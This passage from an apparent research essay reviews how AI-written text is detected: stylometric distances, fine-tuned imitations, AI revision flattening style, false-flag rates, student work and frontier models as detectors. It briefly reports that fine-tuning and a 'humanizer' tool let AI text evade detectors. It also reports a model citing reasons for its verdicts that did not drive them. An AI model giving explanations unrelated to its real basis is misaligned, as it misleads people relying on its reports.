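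GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth were the hardest to detect, and BERT recognised only 79% of them. (Alsadhan reports an overall accuracy of 90.2% for this pair, but the success rates for real and imitated poems, 92.0% and 78.6%, average 85.3%.) The other imitations were mostly detected, as were the models' imitations of French novelists. However, Alsadhan used trained classifiers, so the imitations might not form separate groups in a tree built without labels.

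### Training a model on an author's books

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. It continues the model's training on chosen texts, which can change how likely the model is to pick any word, including "the" and "of".

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning as ways to imitate an author's style. The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a long prompt that included 20 excerpts by the author. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors.

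Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of those from the fine-tuned models and none of the human ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Graduate-trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones, but they judged the fine-tuned passages closer to the author's style an estimated 74% of the time.

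The 3% represents one of only 30 fine-tuned passages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The prompted passages also came from three models instead of one and covered 50 authors instead of 30. Neither the small sample nor these differences could account for so large a drop.

Pangram and GPTZero are trained detectors, and their scores do not measure stylometric distance. A text can evade a detector because it differs from the machine texts in the detector's training data, even if its use of function words is not close to the imitated author's. The study therefore does not show whether the fine-tuned passages would cluster with the authors' own work in a dendrogram.

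Indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuned models might reproduce an author's word rates. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained small GPT-2 models, each on one author's books. Every model predicted new text by its own author better than the others did, which identified all eight authors correctly. Models trained only on function words also learned something of each author's habits, though they did less well. Further training can therefore capture the patterns that Burrows' Delta measures, but a model that predicts an author's words well may not generate new text with the same word rates. A direct test would generate several thousand words from a fine-tuned model and check whether they fall nearest to the author's writing, nearest to the ordinary model's output, or between the two.

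Stories by fine-tuned models may still be recognizable by their plots. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published human stories with stories that five recent models wrote from the same premises. A classifier trained on 257 storytelling features, such as whether the plot jumps around in time and whether the narrator spells out the theme, scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives human and machine texts equal weight. It scored 93.9 on stories edited for style. Chakrabarty and colleagues' models wrote from detailed descriptions of what should happen, so such storytelling habits had little chance to appear.

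### Where a revised text should fall

When a model revises a person's draft, the text has two sources. A simple way to think about its position is to suppose that revision moves each word's rate some fraction w of the way from the author's rate to the model's usual one:

revised rate = (1 − w) × author's rate + w × model's usual rate

If w is 0, nothing changes, and if w is 1, the author's style disappears. At values in between, all the drafts move towards the same point, so the differences between them shrink. When w is 0.25, their standard deviation falls by 25% and their variance by 44%.

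In the earlier four-text example, the centre of the human group has z-scores of −1, 1 and 0 for "the", "I" and "and", and the centre of the machine group has 1, −1 and 0. If AI revision moves a draft from the human centre a quarter of the way to the machine centre, its scores become −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Text X, the chatbot's story that joined the human branch, had the same scores. A lightly revised human draft and an unusual machine story can therefore match in this way, and no distance measure based on those words could separate them.

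### What rewriting changed

Van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, which averaged 244 words. When he asked them to improve the stories, each of his 13 style markers moved in the same direction under all three models. On average, the share of function words fell by 8%, first-person pronouns by 9% and contractions by 31%. For example, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%.

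Asking the models simply to rewrite the stories had almost the same effect as asking for improvements. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by about a third, from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76. This instruction limited the models' additions, such as emotional words, more than their removals, such as function words.

The changes seem to move texts towards one polished register. Contractions, for example, fell in transcripts of speech but rose slightly in written recollections that were already formal. This might help explain why Shan and colleagues concluded that AI editors, unlike AI writers, have no consistent stylometric footprint. If editors move every text towards the same register, the direction of the change depends on the text's original style.

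On van Nuenen's style map, the rewrites from all three models moved towards a similar region and clustered more tightly than the originals. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features, with a median fall in variance of 26%. But their average distance from the centre of their group fell by only 9%, so they remained fairly diverse. Van Nuenen included no stories written entirely by the models, so the map can't show whether the rewrites reached a cluster of machine-written text or only moved towards one.

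*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss of variety. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revise 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text by averaging five measures of complexity, including variety of vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. They report that revision reduced the variance of these scores by 21% to 50%.

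In the simple model above, those figures correspond to moving 11% to 29% of the way towards a common point. Most revised texts would then still be closer to their originals than to the AI model's usual style. The true movement could be larger, though, because the formula ignores any new variation the AI models introduce.

The range of 21% to 50% also leaves out some weaker results. Of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main table, ten show a significant fall in variance, one of them of only 18%. Of the other two, one shows a fall of 16% that was not significant, and the other shows a rise of 23%, when Llama rewrote the abstracts to improve their grammar. Some of the five measures depend on text length, so the variance could have fallen partly because revision made the texts more similar in length. Complexity is not a word-frequency distance, so these results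 don't show how far the texts would move under Burrows' Delta.

### Whether the author's style survives

Van Nuenen also tested whether each rewrite was still closest to its own original among all 300. With Burrows' Delta, 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites were, compared with 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's. Gemini's rate is no better than chance. A second set of features, based mainly on short letter sequences, gave similar results. He interprets this as a substantial loss of the signal that links a text to its source.

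Matching each rewrite to its nearest original may exaggerate how much individual style is lost. If three stories score 1, 2 and 3 on some feature and revision adds 1 to each, the first rewrite matches the second original exactly, and the second rewrite matches the third. Both are matched to the wrong story, even though the differences between the stories are intact. Something like this probably happened here, since the models moved all the stories in much the same direction. Subtracting the average change from every rewrite before matching would show how much individual style disappeared.

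Another experiment by Sourati and colleagues suggests that some signs of a writer's personal traits survive AI rewriting. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from people's original writing, then applied them to AI rewrites of the same texts. For the political party of members of Congress, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, still well above the 0.49 expected from guessing. The classifiers also mislabelled Republicans as Democrats more often than the reverse, as would happen if rewriting shifted everyone's style in the same direction.

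### When the human texts aren't purely human

The researchers in these experiments knew which texts a model had revised, but people who collect texts today often won't. Russell and colleagues report that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated.

A human reference group that includes mislabelled AI texts would make models look more human than they are. Take the original model in the earlier table of centres and spreads, where the human spread is 1.0, the machine spread is 0.4 and the squared gap between the centres is 0.5. If a fifth of the supposedly human texts are really the model's, the apparent human centre moves a fifth of the way towards the machine centre, and the squared gap falls to 0.32. The apparent human spread hardly changes, at 0.96, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mislabelling. Many of the mislabelled texts would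 also fall in the machine branch, which would make human and machine writing appear to overlap more than they do.

AI revision affects the reference group differently, because it can make small changes to many texts rather than large changes to a few. Sourati and colleagues looked for signs of this in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 research abstracts, most of them published since 2018. Variance in complexity fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. Months with more AI-written text tended to precede falls in variance on Reddit and among the abstracts, with no clear link for news. The Reddit result is fragile, because the statistical test estimated about 40 quantities from about 60 months of data.

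People may also pick up a model's vocabulary without using the model. Sourati and colleagues suggest that imitation of AI text could be changing the style of news, but they did not test this. Kobak and colleagues, cited by Van Nuenen, found vocabulary shifts in biomedical papers and associated them with AI-assisted writing. It is hard to tell from word counts in published papers whether a scientist used a chatbot or picked up words that chatbots often use. Handwritten exams or recordings of unscripted speech would provide better evidence.

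The effect on clustering would depend on which words people adopt. Russell and colleagues mention "delve" and "tapestry" as words that models overuse, but both are too rare to be among the 100 most frequent words in most collections. Adopting them would therefore barely change a Delta based on a short word list. If people generally used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, the effect would be much larger.

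### The November 2022 baseline

Many researchers keep out chatbot text by taking their human texts from before ChatGPT's release. Beguš did this, as did Nieth and colleagues, and Sourati and colleagues in their rewriting experiment. The cut-off doesn't exclude text written with older aids such as grammar checkers and predictive text.

As the human texts get older relative to the models, differences between people and machines become mixed with differences between periods. Gude and colleagues' comparison of New York Times articles suggests that this may not matter much over a few years. But the research abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT existed, so a researcher who compared only old and new abstracts could wrongly attribute that trend to AI.

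Older texts are also more likely to be in a model's training data. Russell and colleagues took their human stories from Books3, a book collection from 2020. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that Meta and Bloomberg used the same collection to train language models. A human story that was in a model's training data may be unusually predictable to that model, so a test based on perplexity could misclassify it as machine writing.

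Researchers cannot give a new assignment to people who wrote years ago, so Russell and colleagues had a model infer the premise of each published story and turn it into a prompt for the other models. This keeps the plots similar, but the human authors were not working from a prompt and may have had editors and months to revise.

An old baseline can only show how models differ from people writing without chatbots. Comparing models with people as they write now requires recent texts with a reliable record of how they were written. Van Nuenen recommends that archives note whether AI helped to revise or transcribe a text, and which tool was used. Researchers could then plot unassisted, revised and fully generated texts as separate groups.

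## From groups of texts to a judgement on one text

Most of the experiments so far compared groups of texts. A teacher or editor usually wants to know whether a language model wrote one particular text, and even a clear difference between groups may not answer that question.

Suppose that human and machine texts each have a standard deviation of 1 on some measure of style, and their averages are 0.5 apart. With 100 texts in each group, the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the scores follow bell curves, the best cut-off, halfway between the averages, classifies only 60% of texts correctly.

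Groups can be much further apart than this, particularly when researchers combine many features. Even so, a tree or map isn't enough to determine whether a person or a model wrote a new text, because the clustering program places every text somewhere, including one by a person or model unlike any in the collection. Judging a new text requires a decision rule and an estimate of how often that rule is wrong, based on texts of known origin.

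### How often a flag is wrong

How far to trust a verdict also depends on what share of the texts are machine-written. In Zaitsu and colleagues' test of Japanese imitations, the random forest recognised 94.5% of the machine comments and 97.0% of the human ones. Suppose it did equally well on 1,000 new texts, of which models wrote 50. It would catch about 47 of the 50 but also flag 3% of the 950 human texts, or 28 to 29 of them. About 38% of its flags would be wrong.

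The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures.

| Machine texts per 1,000 | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 30 | 76% |
| 50 | 47 | 28–29 | 38% |
| 200 | 189 | 24 | 11% |
| 500 | 472–473 | 15 | 3% |

Odds of the kind Mosteller and Wallace used give the same result. A flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by 0.945/0.030, or 31.5. If the odds were 1 to 19 beforehand, they become about 1.7 to 1. If other evidence, such as an invented source in the bibliography, has already made the odds even, the flag raises them to 31.5 to 1.

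The 3% is uncertain because it represents three of only 100 human comments. The true rate for similar comments could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. In the collection with 50 machine texts, that range would mean 6 to 81 false flags, or 11% to 63% of all flags.

### Student work

O'Sullivan opposes using stylometry to police student work, calling it "wholly inadequate as the sole basis for accusation", although the stories he studied formed clear groups. He considers the method robust for whole collections but unsuited to assessing students, who "are not stylistically coherent subjects". Their style changes as they learn and as they move between assignments and disciplines. Grammar checkers, tutors and classmates can also affect it, as can writing in a second or third language, or while ill or anxious. A tool that compares a new essay with a student's earlier work, or with a collection of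 "authentic" essays, may mistake any of these influences for cheating.

O'Sullivan's argument is strongest against comparing an essay with the same student's earlier writing, because that method assumes each student writes consistently. A classifier that separates human from machine writing relies only on the weaker assumption that students' essays, however much they vary, rarely resemble a model's. But some of the influences he lists could make this false for particular students. Van Nuenen found that AI revision reduced contractions and first-person pronouns, and a tutor who teaches formal prose could well have the same effect on a student's essay.

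Repeated testing increases a student's risk of a false flag. If a program wrongly flags 3% of human essays at random, a student who submits 20 of them has a 46% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors come from a student's usual style, the program will repeatedly flag the same few people, who may then look like repeat offenders.

### The case for detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025) argue in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that some detectors are accurate enough for practical use. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The machine passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

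On medium and long passages, Pangram made almost no errors of either kind. Its error rates rose slightly on short passages, but it still did well on most texts under 50 words. It also caught most machine passages after the researchers disguised them with StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detection. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did less well, as both were vulnerable to the humanizer and unsuitable for very short texts. Jabarian and Imas considered the RoBERTa detector unsuitable for any high-stakes use.

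A detector gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed machine texts. In one analysis, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave each detector the largest difference between its rate of correct flags and its rate of false ones. This can make a detector look more accurate than it is if the threshold is chosen using the same passages it is tested on. Pangram did equally well on medium and long passages with thresholds the researchers set independently, so the choice of threshold can't explain its result.

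Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first choose the rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay below that rate and compare how many machine texts each one still catches. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without missing many more machine texts. In the earlier collection of 1,000 texts, that cap would mean about five false flags instead of 28 or 29. If the detector still caught 47 of the 50 machine texts, about 9% of its flags would be wrong.

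This evidence addresses only part of O'Sullivan's objection. It shows that a detector can have a far lower error rate than the Japanese classifier, but none of the six genres was student essays. The test also compared human passages with AI-generated ones and included no drafts that a person wrote and a model polished. Detection can also fail when a user changes the model, as it did after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on individual authors' books.

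### What labels add

Labels let a program give more weight to the features that separate the two sources, which is especially useful for short texts. Przystalski and colleagues examined the classifiers that had very accurately separated human encyclopedia-style texts from GPT-4's. The features that contributed most included individual words that the language models overused and signs that their grammar was more standardised than people's. Some of these features were also typical of encyclopedia articles, so they might do little to help recognise a machine-written story.

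Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) did a similar test on fiction in *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*. They cut 12 detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one with the same key details but a different structure. They then trained five kinds of classifier on 70% of the texts, using only counts of single words and punctuation marks. The classifiers were between 93% and 98% accurate on excerpts not used in training.

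The researchers showed 119 volunteers five pairs of excerpts and asked which one in each pair came from the model. Of the 595 answers, 297 were correct, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

The best classifier gives each word a fixed weight towards "human" or "machine" and adds the weights up, so the researchers could see what it had learned. GPT-4.1 often replaced plain words with less common synonyms, such as "remarked", "responded" or "mentioned" for "said", and "exquisite" for "beautiful". Each substitution is weak evidence, but a 100-word passage can contain many. When the researchers removed 100 of the most frequent words that carried substantial weight, accuracy fell only to about 88%.

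Many of the most common words, including "the", "a", "he" and "she", had little weight in the classifier. Burrows' Delta with a list of 100 words could therefore miss much of what separated these texts. The classifier could draw on 30,302 words and punctuation marks, and it learned from the labels which ones to use.

However, a classifier learns whatever separates its labelled texts, even if the difference has little to do with machines. GPT-4.1 modernised the novels, which date from the 1920s and 1930s. It changed "to-day" to "today", and "exited" appeared 61 times in the training rewrites but never in the originals. The classifier would therefore rate a living novelist's text as slightly more machine-like for using "today" and "exited". Such words were only a small part of the 190 features that the researchers examined by hand, and most of the rest involved rephrasing.

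The instructions may partly explain the rephrasing. Suvanto and colleagues estimate that word choice in the rewrites was about 22% more varied than in the originals, and they acknowledge that asking for a rewrite may encourage the use of synonyms. A model that writes a scene from scratch has no original wording to avoid. Preliminary experiments suggested that such scenes would also be easy to detect, but the researchers say this needs further work.

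### Writers and models missing from the training data

Excerpts from the same 12 novels appeared in both the training and the test sets, so the 98% doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a new author. McGlinchey and Barclay had earlier run a better test of this in *Using Machine Learning to Distinguish Human-written from Machine-generated Creative Fiction* (2024). They trained classifiers on Christie's novels and ChatGPT's rewrites, then tested them on another Christie novel and one by Sayers. According to Suvanto and colleagues, the scores ranged from 94.2% to 100% across trials. But Christie and Sayers wrote detective fiction in the same country and decade, and ChatGPT produced all the machine texts.

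Text from a model that a detector was not trained on can be harder to recognise. McGlinchey and Barclay describe a 2023 study in which Elkhatat and colleagues compared five detectors. Three caught all of the GPT-3.5 texts. With GPT-4, the best caught 80%, another caught 40%, and the other three caught only 20% each. Ghostbuster, a more sophisticated detector built for ChatGPT text, scored 6.8% lower overall when its developers tested it on another model's writing.

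Developers also change their models' habits. Russell and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than its predecessors, so a classifier that relies on dashes would miss more of its texts. A good test therefore leaves one model out of the training data and measures how many of that model's texts the classifier catches. It also leaves out a group of human writers, since a classifier trained on professional novelists may misjudge a teenager.

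A measure that needs no training does not depend on particular models. For this reason, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya's *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta* proposes a version of Cosine Delta that counts trigrams (sequences of three items) and applies it to Russian diary entries. But to judge a single text, one still has to decide how large a distance is suspicious, and that requires texts of known origin.

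### Judging the plot instead of the words

If a user can change a text's wording to evade a detector, features deeper than wording may be more durable. StoryScope, by Russell and colleagues, tests this idea with a storytelling classifier. The study's 61,608 stories average about 4,750 words. Five models wrote from the human authors' premises: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

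Russell and colleagues had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 stories under headings such as character, plot and time, and compare the versions that different writers had produced from one premise. It used those comparisons to propose questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as how often a story jumps in time. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story, and the researchers trained a classifier on the answers to separate human from machine stories. In a small check, two people's answers agreed with Gemini's at least as well as with each other's.

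The classifier's macro-F1 was 96.0% with all 304 questions. When the researchers removed 47 that depended on style, leaving 257 about the story itself, it was 93.2%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine labels. Each F1 score combines the share of texts given a label that belong to that class and the share of texts in that class that were given the label.

Human and machine stories differed in many small tendencies. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of machine stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of machine stories had no subplots, as did 57% of human ones. Neither feature is strong evidence about a single story. A narrator who explains the theme multiplies the odds of machine authorship by only about 1.5 (0.77/0.52). The classifier did well because it combined hundreds of such clues.

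Plot can separate two stories even when their wording is very similar. Suppose a person and a model both write about a man who discovers that his late father had a second family. Both may use "the", "he" and "was" at the same rates, but the person starts at the funeral and works backwards, while the model starts with the first clue and ends with a lesson about forgiveness. Replacing clichés with fresher phrases would not change the order of events or the ending.

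Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove seven kinds of typical AI phrasing, including clichés and overwrought prose. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. This is good evidence that phrase-level editing doesn't hide the storytelling, but the test involved only one model. The editing also didn't change the plot, which a determined user could do by, for example, asking for flashbacks and an unresolved ending.

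Plot and wording are also less distinct than they appear from the numbers. The researchers treated the density of sensory description as a feature of the story, along with whether a character's fear appears as a tight chest or as the word "afraid". An editor could change both without altering any events.

For unedited stories, word-based measures still worked better. A classifier using 144 conventional measures, including the rates of 100 function words, reached 99.8%. That score is for long stories by models represented in the training data. The human stories all came from one book collection, so traces of how those books were converted to text files may have raised the score.

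The 93.2% and the other reported scores together imply that the classifier mislabelled about 11% of the human stories but only 2% of the machine ones. This imbalance matters when judging a single story. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 49 machine texts and 107 human ones in the earlier collection of 1,000 texts with 50 by models, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more machine stories.

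### Asking a language model who wrote a text

The newest language models can judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text, even without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, researchers gave 72 models one text at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. The models had no web access or sample texts for comparison. The ten models in the main test judged 36,427 texts, averaging about 750 words, from 24 public collections that included student essays, fiction, news and peer reviews.

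The table compares four of these models with version 4.1 of Pangram. The third column covers texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose.

| Detector | Fully AI texts recognised | AI prose with human ideas recognised | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 83.3% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 82.4% | 0.10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 81.3% | 0.01% |
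| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 62.5% | 2.15% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | Not scored | 0.00% |

The researchers measured false flags on 9,687 English texts that they were confident people had written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of them and Pangram none. The corpus includes 657 essays by learners of English, one of the groups that O'Sullivan worries about. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a sample of 860 texts because of its cost. It flagged none of the 229 human texts and recognised 96.5% of the fully AI ones. This ability is new, since GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged both prose and ideas correctly for only 27% of the same sample, compared with 91% for Fable 5.2.

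Most of the errors involved mixed authorship. The models missed about one in six of the texts with human ideas and AI prose, and DeepSeek missed more than a third. Some of these count as errors only because the researchers classed any text that had passed through a model as AI prose. In one of the collections, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram's developers use a different definition, under which a student who had fixed a few commas with a chatbot would still be a human author, so the researchers didn't score Pangram on these texts.

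The false-positive rate may also be higher on new texts. On 1,000 news articles published after the release of all the models tested, the leading models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram considered human. Some of the flagged articles may be machine-written, since nobody knows for certain who wrote them. If they were all human, about 9% of a detector's flags would be wrong at the 0.5% rate in the collection with 50 machine texts, and about 50% would be wrong at the 5% rate.

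A model can also explain its verdict, but the explanation may not be the real reason for it. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before the era of chatbots as proof that a text was human. When it used this argument about AI-written prose with human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 texts to 2026, almost none of its verdicts changed. A teacher shouldn't treat a convincing explanation as additional evidence.

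### How separable current models are

The researchers also tested whether five of the models could name the source of a machine-written text. They generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, the newest from October 2026. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. It rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

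The best of these detectors can therefore still easily distinguish the writing of the three largest companies' models, but versions from the same company are much harder to tell apart. The detectors may have too little information about the newest versions to identify them, and a classifier trained on labelled examples might do better.

Some models from different companies also write alike. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The researchers think this fits with reports that the two companies trained their models on Claude's output, and a separate stylometric analysis found the same resemblance. The 99.8% figure therefore overstates how reliable an answer of "Claude" is, because it leaves out texts by other companies' models that resemble Claude's.

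The same approach can sometimes identify a human writer. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It used clues other than style as well. In a separate set of published reviews, it named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work but only 17% of the others. Accuracy also depended on how familiar the reviewer was to the model. Among the conference reviewers, it was right 76% of the time for those it rated most familiar and never for those it rated completely unfamiliar, so it would be unlikely to name a student who had published nothing.
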